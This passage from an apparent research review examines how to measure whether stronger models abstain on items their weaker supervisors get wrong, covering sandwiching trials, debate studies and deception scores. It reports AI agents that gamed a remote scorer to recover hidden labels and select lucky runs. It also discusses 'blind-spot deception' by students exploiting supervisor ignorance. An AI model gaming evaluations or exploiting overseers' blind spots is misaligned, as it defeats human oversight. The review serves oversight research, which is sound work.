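Choosing the best of many results has a similar effect. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 versions of a student, all with a true accuracy of 83%. Each score on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the best would be about 2.2 points too high on average, which adds 0.11 to PGR. Supervisor-error recall is measured on only 300 items, so if true recall is near 50%, the best of 20 scores would be about 5.4 points too high. The real inflation is smaller because the versions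 answer the same items and their scores tend to move together, but recall is still more vulnerable to it than accuracy.

Wen and colleagues saw a more aggressive form of this problem with their team of AI agents. They removed all labels from the agents' working environment and returned only PGR scores from a remote server. The agents still used the scores to recover some true answers and to select lucky training runs. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some agents also found patterns in the data that revealed labels without help from either model. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty in the coding task.

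Wen and colleagues recommend testing the finished method on entirely new datasets, which is good advice for human researchers too. Before opening the scoring answers, the experimenter should write down the stopping rule, the threshold rule and the abstention scores to be reported. If a bug requires rescoring, the experimenter should report how many times this happened.

### A trial with people

The experimenter has less control over what a human supervisor knows. Participants remember earlier questions, learn from feedback and differ widely in ability. The trial by Bowman and colleagues shows how these problems arise.

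It used four-option questions from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. They could consult a 52-billion-parameter chat model, which had the story in its context but often made mistakes. On MMLU, participants had to give it the question themselves. On both tasks, they could restart the conversation if they suspected its answers were now based on something false.

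Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, giving each answer one of five confidence levels from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. Bowman and colleagues computed calibration error as the difference between confidence and accuracy at each level, averaged over the five levels. They also combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence.

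| Who answered | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Weighted vote of people alone | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Assistant alone | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Assistant, best prompting method | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| One person with assistant | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Weighted vote of people with assistant | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
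| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

People with the assistant clearly outperformed both people alone and the assistant alone. Their average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On MMLU, their final confidence was about 5 points higher than their accuracy.

The errors at the highest confidence matter most for abstention. On MMLU, the weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and 81% of those answers were correct, so about 16 of the 22 errors in the whole set occurred at maximum confidence. Declining to answer the less certain questions would have avoided only the other 6. On QuALITY, about 11 of the 14 errors were among the 89 most confident answers. This is partly because the voting formula multiplies the participants' probabilities as if their errors were independent. If two people each choose the same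 answer with 80% confidence, their combined confidence is about 98%, even if the same plausible claim from the assistant misled them both.

The results cover only four participants per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for scoring too high without the assistant (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, against averages of 57% and 49% for the others). The exclusions fit the sandwiching design, but they meant choosing supervisors using the true answers to the experiment's own questions. A short screening test on separate questions, with a cut-off fixed in advance, would serve the same purpose without using those answers.

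Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them explore different ways of using the assistant. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would get no such feedback. The feedback seems to have had little effect on accuracy, as participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. It could affect confidence more, because someone who repeatedly sees when the assistant was wrong can learn how far to trust it. Bowman and colleagues planned to replace the feedback with practice on a different task.

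### What the trial would need to measure abstention

Nobody in this trial could decline to answer. On QuALITY, the software submitted whatever option was selected when time ran out, so guesses could not be distinguished from judgements. To measure abstention, the experimenter must let the model decline and must record much more about the participants.

Participants should judge each item both before and after they see the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues used different questions with and without the assistant, so no question has both judgements, and we cannot tell where the assistant corrected or misled a person. The first judgement is especially important because a supervisor who always accepted the model's answer would make exactly the model's errors. A model that abstained when it was unsure would then seem to be detecting the supervisor's mistakes when it was only detecting its own.

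Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use the same imaginary judge, who believes everything, to argue against evaluating oversight by the judge's accuracy alone. This judge is accurate as long as the model is honest, but provides no oversight. They instead compare the probability the judge gives the true answer when a model argues for it with the probability the judge gives the false answer when a model argues for that. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The judge who believes everything would score zero because the two probabilities would be equal.

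Participants also need a "cannot judge" option. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, included similar options in a sandwiching experiment about planning websites. Users chose between a model's proposals, but could also reply that a question was outside their concern or beyond their understanding. A language model played the user in most of the experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how often people would admit that they don't understand. It is best to require a guess after every "cannot judge", so that the experimenter can analyse the results with and without those items.

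The option will mean different things to different people unless the payment gives it a fixed meaning. A proper scoring rule does this by making it best for people to report the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, for example, charges $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability that the chosen answer is right and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. For someone whose real belief is $b$, the expected penalty is

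$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest when $p = b$. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. On a question with two options, the experimenter can set a fixed penalty of 0.21 for "cannot judge", so that choosing it lowers the expected penalty only for someone who is less than 70% sure. A simpler scheme that gives a reward in proportion to the confidence placed on the correct answer would push everyone who leans towards one option to report 100%.

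Several people should judge each item independently, because an error that most of them make suggests that the item is hard for anyone without the expertise, while one person's error may be an oversight. The experimenter has to specify in advance whether "the supervisor" is each individual or the group's vote. On Bowman and colleagues' MMLU questions, the group's vote without the assistant would get 34 out of 100 wrong, and a typical individual about 43. Both are too few errors to estimate recall precisely, so a trial of abstention needs many more questions than this one had.

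### How informative people's confidence is

Experiments on debate provide the best evidence about judges' confidence. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful of these studies for our purpose in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people, about half of whom held a false general belief about the topic they would judge. There were ten specific questions about each of ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the arguments and did both again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the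 main debate condition. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues then measured accuracy on only the more confident judgements. Across two debate conditions, 61.3% of all judgements were correct. Accuracy was 74.0% among judgements with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among the 27.6% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85. Confidence was therefore informative, but after discarding almost three quarters of the judgements, one in four of those left was still wrong. The published percentages imply a pool of roughly 220 judgements, so the 75.0% figure is based on about 60 and has an interval of about 11 points either way.

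The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". Its ratings can be used to rank judgements, but a rating of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right, so a study of abstention should ask for probabilities.

Voting improved the judges' accuracy more than group discussion did. After the debate, a simple vote was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%, while discussion left accuracy almost unchanged. This is a reason to collect independent verdicts before any discussion. Language models had mixed results as judges. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak model may therefore be a poor substitute for a person when the supervisor has to weigh arguments.

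High confidence was less reliable in other studies. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The average Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who reported 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy average. Under both conditions, people were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80%. Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) were overconfident between 90% and 100% in every condition, although those who judged debates between humans were underconfident below 90%. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), accuracy did not rise with confidence, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

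*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared 21 judges and found that their accuracy and calibration varied more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some judges were much better than others at resisting a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. A supervisor-error region based on one or two people may therefore reflect those people more than non-experts in general.

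### Errors marked inside a solution

A correct final answer can hide a supervisor's misunderstanding. For example, a supervisor may reject a flawed proof because of a step that is sound, and the verdict will still match the answer key. Catching this requires reference data that identify the actual flaw.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of this kind, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mixed set that includes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each has long solutions that experts either confirmed or marked with specific errors. The science set, built on GPQA Diamond, has 382 solutions that the experts consider reliable enough to use, half of them flawed. The programming set has 1,266. For surgery, law and Lojban, experts judged the solutions sentence by sentence.

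Recchia and colleagues tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 could tell that a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the flaw. Some models did much better at the first task than the second. On the science set, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions but worse at explaining what was wrong with them. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of them, and human experts found it in 26%.

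Such data can change the supervisor-error region considerably. Suppose the 1,000 items in the example are worked solutions, and the supervisor correctly rejects 300 flawed ones but finds the real flaw in only 200 of them. If it gives the wrong verdict on 300 other items, it makes 300 errors judged by verdicts alone, but 400 when its reasons are checked too. An experimenter who looked only at verdicts would count a student's abstentions on the additional 100 items as needless. The student can also state which step it doubts, and the experimenter can compare it with the step the experts marked.

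The drawback is that experts agree less about what is wrong than about whether something is wrong. On the medical set, a single clinician's description of the error matched the reference only 34% of the time, and on one of the programming tests the experts reached 60%. Recchia and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds another source of mistakes. Experts or models inserted many of the flaws into solutions, so these flaws may differ from the errors a supervisor would meet in practice. Reporting the abstention scores with both versions of the region is therefore sensible.

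The datasets suit sandwiching because model performance on them varies so much. Llama 3.3 70B, often the weakest model tested, could be the supervisor, a better but still imperfect model could be the student, and the experts' marks could be the ground truth.

### When experts know only part of the answer

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from specialists who can each judge only one option. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

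For a question with $K$ options, the experimenter picks one of $K$ specialists at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives the true answer. A "no" rules out one wrong option, chosen at random. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $q$ the share of "no" items on which the model avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct model always avoids it. A wrong model has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, so it hits the excluded one with probability $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

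$$1-q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

With four options and an accuracy of 83%, the model would avoid the excluded option about 94.3% of the time, and the formula converts that back to 83%. The estimate is correct on average but noisier than one from true answers. For $n$ "no" answers, its variance is $(A+K-2)(1-A)/n$. Matching the precision of $n$ true answers takes $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many "no" answers, or about 3.4 times as many here.

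Yin and colleagues reduce the noise by combining the estimates from both kinds of answer, giving more weight to the less variable one. If the 1,000 scoring items had four options each, asking one question per item would yield about 250 "yes" answers and 750 "no" answers. The combined estimate of the student's accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 for a complete answer key.

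Experimenters can use the same protocol to study abstention. When the supervisor's label is wrong, one question exposes the error if it goes to the specialist for the supervisor's option, who says "no", or the specialist for the correct option, who says "yes". With four options, this happens half the time, so the experimenter would identify about 150 of the supervisor's 300 errors. Because the specialist is chosen at random, those 150 are a fair sample, and the share on which the student abstains estimates its recall to within about 8 points, compared with 6 if all 300 were known. The same procedure would confirm about 175 of the supervisor's 700 correct labels, enough to estimate how often the student abstains needlessly.

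These calculations assume that specialists are never wrong. If specialists mistakenly rejected a correct option 4% of the time, about 7 of the supervisor's correct labels would appear among its identified errors. The method also needs questions whose options match fields of expertise, and few ordinary exam questions have such options. When there are many options and accuracy is low, its estimates are too noisy to use on small samples. On a Japanese dataset of company reports from 16 industries, the estimate from "no" answers alone was 10.8% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while the ordinary estimate was 19.4%. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from existing labels, so it is still unknown how reliably real specialists rule out options in their own fields.

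## Marking where the supervisor is wrong

Once scoring begins, the experimenter can find the supervisor-error region by comparing the supervisor's saved label for each item with the true answer. A small model usually outputs a probability instead of a label, so the experimenter needs a rule for converting one to the other, normally taking the more probable answer. If the reference labels are sound, the rest of the comparison involves no judgement. Some researchers instead mark the supervisor's limits by its confidence or by item difficulty. These measures pick out different items and can change which student looks worst.

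### Four kinds of item

In the running example, if 120 of the student's 170 mistakes again repeat the supervisor's errors, the 1,000 yes/no items divide as follows.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Supervisor wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

An abstention on any of the 650 items that both get right is wasted. The 50 items that only the supervisor gets right are new mistakes by the student, and the 180 that only the student gets right are corrections. There are 130 more corrections than new mistakes, which accounts for the student's whole gain over its supervisor, from 70% to 83%. An abstention on one of the 180 flags a supervisor error but also withholds a correct answer.

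On the remaining 120 items, both give the same wrong answer, so comparing them reveals nothing. On a task with four options, two wrong answers can differ, so the experimenter should count identical and different wrong answers separately.

Student and supervisor agree on 770 items, the 650 that both get right and the 120 that both get wrong. Agreement is 77% overall, but 93% where the supervisor is right and only 40% where it is wrong. Overall agreement is also lower than the student's accuracy, which happens on a yes/no task whenever the student corrects more of the supervisor's errors than it repeats.

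### Low confidence as a substitute

Researchers often treat the items the supervisor is unsure about as the items it can't supervise. To see how much this differs from marking its errors, suppose the supervisor in the example is perfectly calibrated, so its confidence always matches its chance of being right. On 600 items its confidence is below 75% and averages 60%. On the other 400 it averages 85%.

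| Supervisor's confidence | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 75% or above | 400 | 340 | 60 |

The low-confidence region contains 80% of the supervisor's errors, but the supervisor labels most of the items in it correctly. Better calibration can't solve this. A supervisor choosing between two answers has at least 50% confidence in the one it picks, so if it is calibrated, it is wrong on at most about half of any group of items selected by confidence, even if it is purely guessing on them.

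The 60 confident errors lie outside the region. They are arguably the most important errors to catch, because a supervisor who is sure of an answer has no reason to ask for help. *Trust Functions* cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the data shift.

The example is also close to the best case. Burns and colleagues found that their small models' labels were typically well calibrated, but people's confidence can be much less informative. In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the errors in the assisted group's vote on MMLU would have fallen outside a low-confidence region.

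The theoretical analysis by Lang and colleagues distinguishes a teacher's abstentions from its errors. A teacher may leave items unlabelled because it isn't confident, but it can still be wrong on up to half of the items it labels in each class.

The supervisor's confidence is still worth recording because, unlike the true answers, it is available in deployment. Its best use is to divide the error region after that region has been marked. In the example, the experimenter would report results separately for the 240 hesitant errors and the 60 confident ones. A student that abstains only on the hesitant errors may add little information beyond the supervisor's own confidence.

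### Difficulty as a substitute

Difficulty is a property of the item, so a difficulty score marks the same items for every supervisor. If a supervisor misreads negations, the score will miss many easy questions that it gets wrong. The score will also mark some hard questions that the supervisor gets right, through luck or because it knows the subject.

There is also no single measure of difficulty. Burns and colleagues used three:

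- Chess puzzles have ratings based on how well people solve them. But these describe the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to predict only the first, and a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model.
- For language tasks, they rated an item by the smallest model that consistently got it right. Suppose that, of four models of increasing size, only the second gets an item wrong. The item then has the difficulty level of the third model, even though the smallest answered correctly. If the smallest model is the supervisor, a difficulty cut-off could mark one of its correct labels as beyond its ability.
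- They also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and turned many such judgements into a rating. This matched human difficulty levels and weak-model confidence fairly well on contest mathematics, but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

### Error rates for human panels

A model that always gives its most probable answer is either right or wrong on an item, but a panel of people can be partly wrong, so each item $i$ needs an error rate $e_i$, the share of the panel whose label differs from the true answer. If four out of five people get an item wrong, $e_i$ is 0.8. The size of the region is then the sum of the error rates, which equals the average number of errors per panel member, and abstaining on item $i$ counts as catching $e_i$ of an error.

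Panels with the same average error rate can make very different patterns of errors. Suppose everyone on one panel is wrong on the same 300 of the 1,000 items, while each member of another panel has an independent 30% chance of error on every item. Both panels average 30% error, but a majority vote of five people would be wrong on 300 items with the first panel and only about 163 with the second. More importantly, the second panel's errors are unrelated to the items, so no student could predict them.

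The spread of the error rates distinguishes the two panels. Let $m$ be the average error rate, $V$ the variance of the observed rates across items and $k$ the number of people. If the members judge independently and are about equally able, the variance of the underlying rates is approximately

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{kV - m(1-m)}{k-1}$$

For the panel that shares its errors, $V$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 0.21. For the panel with scattered errors, $V$ is about 0.042 with five members, and $\sigma^2$ is zero. An estimate of $\sigma^2$ near zero means the panel's mistakes are mostly individual slips, so the experiment can't show whether a student recognises what non-experts get wrong.

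Error rates from small panels are useful when pooled across many items but too noisy for single items. If half of all non-experts would get an item wrong, the error rate observed in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

### Which errors students copy

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors. This is surprising, because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels and the researchers didn't stop training early. The trend also held for a measure based on the student's probabilities instead of its final answers. One possible explanation is that pretrained models are poor at reproducing each other's mistakes when training data are limited. With the confidence loss, agreement with the supervisor fell below the student's accuracy in a handful of the most successful settings, as it does in the running example.

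A student can repeat its supervisor's error without having copied it. On a yes/no task, a student that guessed at random would repeat half of its supervisor's errors. In the example, the student repeats 40%, compared with the 17% expected if its mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's. The excess could come from imitation or from items that are hard for both models.

The ceiling model helps to separate these explanations because it never trains on weak labels. If it is wrong on 60 of the 300 items the supervisor got wrong, at least 60 of the student's 120 repeated errors are on items that the same model can get right with better training. Even if all 100 of the ceiling model's mistakes were among those 300 items, there would be at least 20 such repeated errors.

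Burns and colleagues also tested directly how the pattern of errors affects imitation. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers as supervisor and student on a mid-sized model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were right.

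They then randomly flipped true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of an easily imitated supervisor. The student recovered roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips, which suggests training filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

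In further tests on several language datasets, Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident, keeping the error rate the same. PGR varied widely. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

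These results make abstention harder to measure. If a student rarely abstains in the region, it may have failed to recognise a pattern in the supervisor's errors, or the errors may be random.

Experimenters can test whether the supervisor's errors are recognisable by training a separate classifier to predict, from the item alone, whether the supervisor will be wrong. The classifier should learn from true answers to items outside the scoring set. If even a strong model can't do this better than chance, a low score for the student is weak evidence about the student. If it can, its performance gives a rough estimate of how much of the region where the supervisor is wrong was recognisable.

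### Yang and colleagues' deception score

Yang and colleagues used confidence to see where a student's mistakes fell relative to its supervisor's limits. For the experiments on harmless responses described earlier, they used 4,000 pairs of responses with true labels to train the supervisor and the ceiling model, another 4,000 for weak supervision and 4,000 for testing. The main experiments used models from the GPT-2 and OPT families and Mistral-7B, and additional tests used Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

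Let $M_w(x)$ and $M_c(x)$ be the confidence of the supervisor and the ceiling model, both trained on true labels, in the correct response to item $x$. Let $M_0(x)$ and $M_1(x)$ be the student's confidence without and with the conflicting objective. With 0.75 as the threshold for knowing an answer, the deception score is

$$\text{DS} = \frac{|\{x : M_0(x) \ge 0.5 > M_1(x),\ M_c(x) \ge 0.75 > M_w(x)\}|}{|\{x : M_0(x) \ge 0.5 > M_1(x)\}|}$$

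If the conflict spoils 100 right answers, and 40 of them are on items that the ceiling model can answer correctly but the supervisor can't, the score is 0.4.

Yang and colleagues created the conflict either by adding a training term that pushed the student further towards the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way, or by adding 4,000 pairs labelled for helpfulness. When they trained the models to score responses, all the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor. The scores still grew with the capability gap when they used thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, and when they trained the models directly on preferences.

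A high score isn't remarkable if a large share of all items are known only to the stronger model. With GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than that share as students became stronger, and concluded that stronger students are themselves more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation is that a student trained on weak labels is likely to be least secure where those labels are wrong or uncertain, so a small push in another direction will change its answers there first. One published example fits this well. GPT-2, the supervisor, had a confidence of 0.43 in the correct response, and the ceiling version of Mistral-7B had 0.99. The student was barely right without the conflict, with a confidence of 0.53, and its confidence fell to 0.30 with the conflict.

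Yang and colleagues also compared students trained without any conflict with the ceiling model. The students' mistakes again occurred in the area known only to the stronger model, and more so as the capability gap grew, though the scores were lower than with a conflict. The researchers acknowledge that this result is ambiguous, because a stronger student may receive a larger share of wrong labels in that area. They can't separate this effect from a greater tendency to deceive, so they rely mainly on the experiments with a conflict.

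### Blind spots and confident mistakes

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* uses a narrower measure that doesn't need a ceiling model. It counts a student's mistake as "blind-spot deception" if the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. If $C_s$ and $C_w$ are the student's and supervisor's confidence in the correct response, and $\tau$ is a chosen margin, the score is

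$$d_{\text{BS}}^{\tau} = \frac{|\{x : C_s(x) < 0.5-\tau,\ |C_w(x)-0.5| < \tau\}|}{|\{x : \text{student wrong on } x\}|}$$

With $\tau = 0.25$, the student must give the correct response a probability below 25%, and the supervisor must give it between 25% and 75%. A broader version of the score also includes cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong.

The study used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one on two sets of preference data, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. It trained the supervisor by ordinary fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning from human preferences. It trained the student by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning from the supervisor's preferences. This gave four combinations on each dataset, with the following scores at $\tau = 0.25$:

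| Supervisor's training → student's training | PKU: blind-spot | PKU: broad | HH: blind-spot | HH: broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning → fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.138 |
| Fine-tuning → reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.162 | 0.238 |
| Reinforcement learning → fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| Reinforcement learning → reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.486 | 0.073 | 0.300 |

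On HH-RLHF, the choice of score changes which combination looks worst. The blind-spot score is highest when only the student was trained by reinforcement learning, while the broad score is highest when both models were. The two scores differ by 0.227 when both were, so about 23% of the student's mistakes were confident errors that the blind-spot score leaves out because the supervisor was confidently wrong on the same items.

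The paper's main finding is that blind-spot scores were higher where the student's confidence varied more across repeated rounds of labelling by the supervisor. The rank correlation was 0.929, or 0.893 without the most extreme case. But this finding rests on only eight settings, which share four supervisors, and the paper calls it exploratory. The same variance had a rank correlation of 1.0 with the broad score, so it seems to indicate confident mistakes in general, not specifically mistakes where the supervisor is unsure.

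There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores. The students were wrong on between 47% and 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about what guessing would produce, so there is little sign of a capable student exploiting a weaker supervisor's ignorance. The paper's figures for the highest-scoring combination are also hard to reconcile. It reports an average confidence of 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.117, which would allow at most about 650 of the 5,000 values to be below 0.2, but its blind-spot count at $\tau = 0.30$ requires at least 847. Averaging over different training runs might explain the discrepancy, but the score of 0.457 needs replication.

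### What the confidence-based scores mark

Both scores use confidence, but they divide the items differently. For the calibrated supervisor described earlier, the blind-spot rule would mark the 600 low-confidence items, of which 240 are supervisor errors, and miss the 60 confident errors. Yang and colleagues measure confidence in the correct answer, so their rule would mark all 300 errors. It would also mark the 360 items that the supervisor gets right with low confidence, so more than half of the 660 items it treats as "unknown" to the supervisor would be ones the supervisor labels correctly.

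The supervisor could still catch a student's mistake on one of those 360 items, but not on one of the 300 it actually got wrong. A score that combines the two groups doesn't show how many mistakes the supervisor would miss. Researchers who use either score should also report how many of the counted mistakes fall on items the supervisor actually got wrong.

Like Yang and colleagues' score, "blind-spot deception" describes a pattern of errors, and *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* states that this pattern is not proof of strategic intent. Evidence of intent would have to show that a student's answers depend on what it expects the supervisor to notice. For example, an experimenter could keep the questions and the student's training the same, change only what the student is told about the supervisor's knowledge, and check whether the student gets different questions wrong.

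### Items that both get wrong

In the running example, abstention is most clearly useful on the 120 shared errors, because it would both avoid a student error and flag a supervisor error.

To judge whether 120 is a lot, the experimenter needs to know how many shared errors would occur by chance. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 30% × 17% of the items, or 51. A measure called error consistency expresses the excess on a common scale. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected by chance from their accuracies:

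$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.77-0.632}{1-0.632} = 0.375$$

Unrelated mistakes would give a value of 0. With accuracies of 70% and 83%, the value can range from about −0.28 to about 0.65. It reaches the maximum when all the student's mistakes repeat supervisor errors.

Error consistency works well for yes/no tasks, but on multiple-choice questions it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) proposes a version that avoids this. For each question, it calculates the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities. If both models give 80% to option A and 20% to option B, that probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It then averages these probabilities across questions and corrects for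 chance as error consistency does. On a yes/no task without probabilities, it equals error consistency.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original weak-to-strong datasets. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes before training were less like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the models.

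Goel and colleagues also divided the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Where only the ceiling model was right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time. The other 28.1% were errors that the student's underlying model could have avoided. Where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. That is plausible, but two training runs of the same model often differ on borderline items, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training a second ceiling model with a different random seed would show how much of the 42.2% to expect without the supervisor.

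The averages also indicate how many of the supervisors' errors the stronger models could not correct. The supervisors were right on 79.2% of items and the ceiling models on 86.3%. Goel and colleagues estimate that combining the knowledge of both would raise accuracy to 89.2%. If that figure counts every item that at least one of them gets right, both were wrong on 10.8% of items, or about half of the supervisors' errors. On those items, even a perfectly trained student would have had little chance of correcting the supervisor, and abstaining would have been better.

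A third model used to look for shared errors may make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

The problem may also be growing. Among 130 models on two benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The study compared models of similar accuracy, so it doesn't directly show how a weak supervisor's errors relate to a strong student's. But it does mean experimenters can't assume that a checker from another company is independent. They should measure its error consistency with the student on items with known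 answers before relying on it to find mistakes the supervisor missed.

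## Counting abstentions against the supervisor's errors

Once the supervisor-error region is marked, the experimenter can count how many of the student's abstentions fall inside it. This count measures how well the student flags its supervisor's mistakes, but a student that flags them well can still increase total errors, depending on who decides the items it abstains on.

### Three rates and a random baseline

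Let $W$ be the set of items the supervisor labels wrongly, $R$ the set it labels correctly and $D$ the set on which the student declines to answer. Then

$$\text{supervisor-error recall} = \frac{|D\cap W|}{|W|} \qquad \text{abstention precision} = \frac{|D\cap W|}{|D|} \qquad \text{false-abstention rate} = \frac{|D\cap R|}{|R|}$$

Recall is the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student abstains, and precision is the share of the student's abstentions that fall on those errors. The false-abstention rate is the share of the supervisor's correct labels on which the student abstains. These abstentions count as false even if the student would otherwise have answered incorrectly.

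A student can raise its recall without any skill by abstaining more often, so each rate should be compared with the rate from random abstention on the same number of items. A student that abstained on 200 of the 1,000 items at random would abstain on about 60 of the supervisor's 300 errors and 140 of its 700 correct labels. The student's recall and false-abstention rate would both be 20%, the share of items on which it abstains, and its precision would be 30%, the supervisor's error rate. The number of errors on which it abstains would usually fall between 49 and 71. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and documents, includes a random abstainer among its baselines for the same reason.

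Recall minus the false-abstention rate is zero for a student that abstains at random, however often it abstains. Precision is harder to compare across experiments because it depends on how often the supervisor is wrong. A student with a recall of 50% and a false-abstention rate of 7.1% has a precision of 75% when the supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, but 44% when it is wrong on 10%.

### Two students who abstain equally often

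Suppose two students would each make the running example's 170 mistakes if they had to answer every item, and 120 of those mistakes would be on items the supervisor also gets wrong. Each student abstains on a different set of 200 items.

| | Student A | Student B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on supervisor errors | 150 | 110 | 60 |
| – student would be wrong | 80 | 100 | 24 |
| – student would be right | 70 | 10 | 36 |
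| Abstentions on other items | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| – student would be wrong | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| – student would be right | 30 | 50 | 130 |
| Supervisor-error recall | 50% | 37% | 20% |
| Abstention precision | 75% | 55% | 30% |
| False-abstention rate | 7.1% | 12.9% | 20% |
| Selective risk | 8.75% | 3.75% | 17% |

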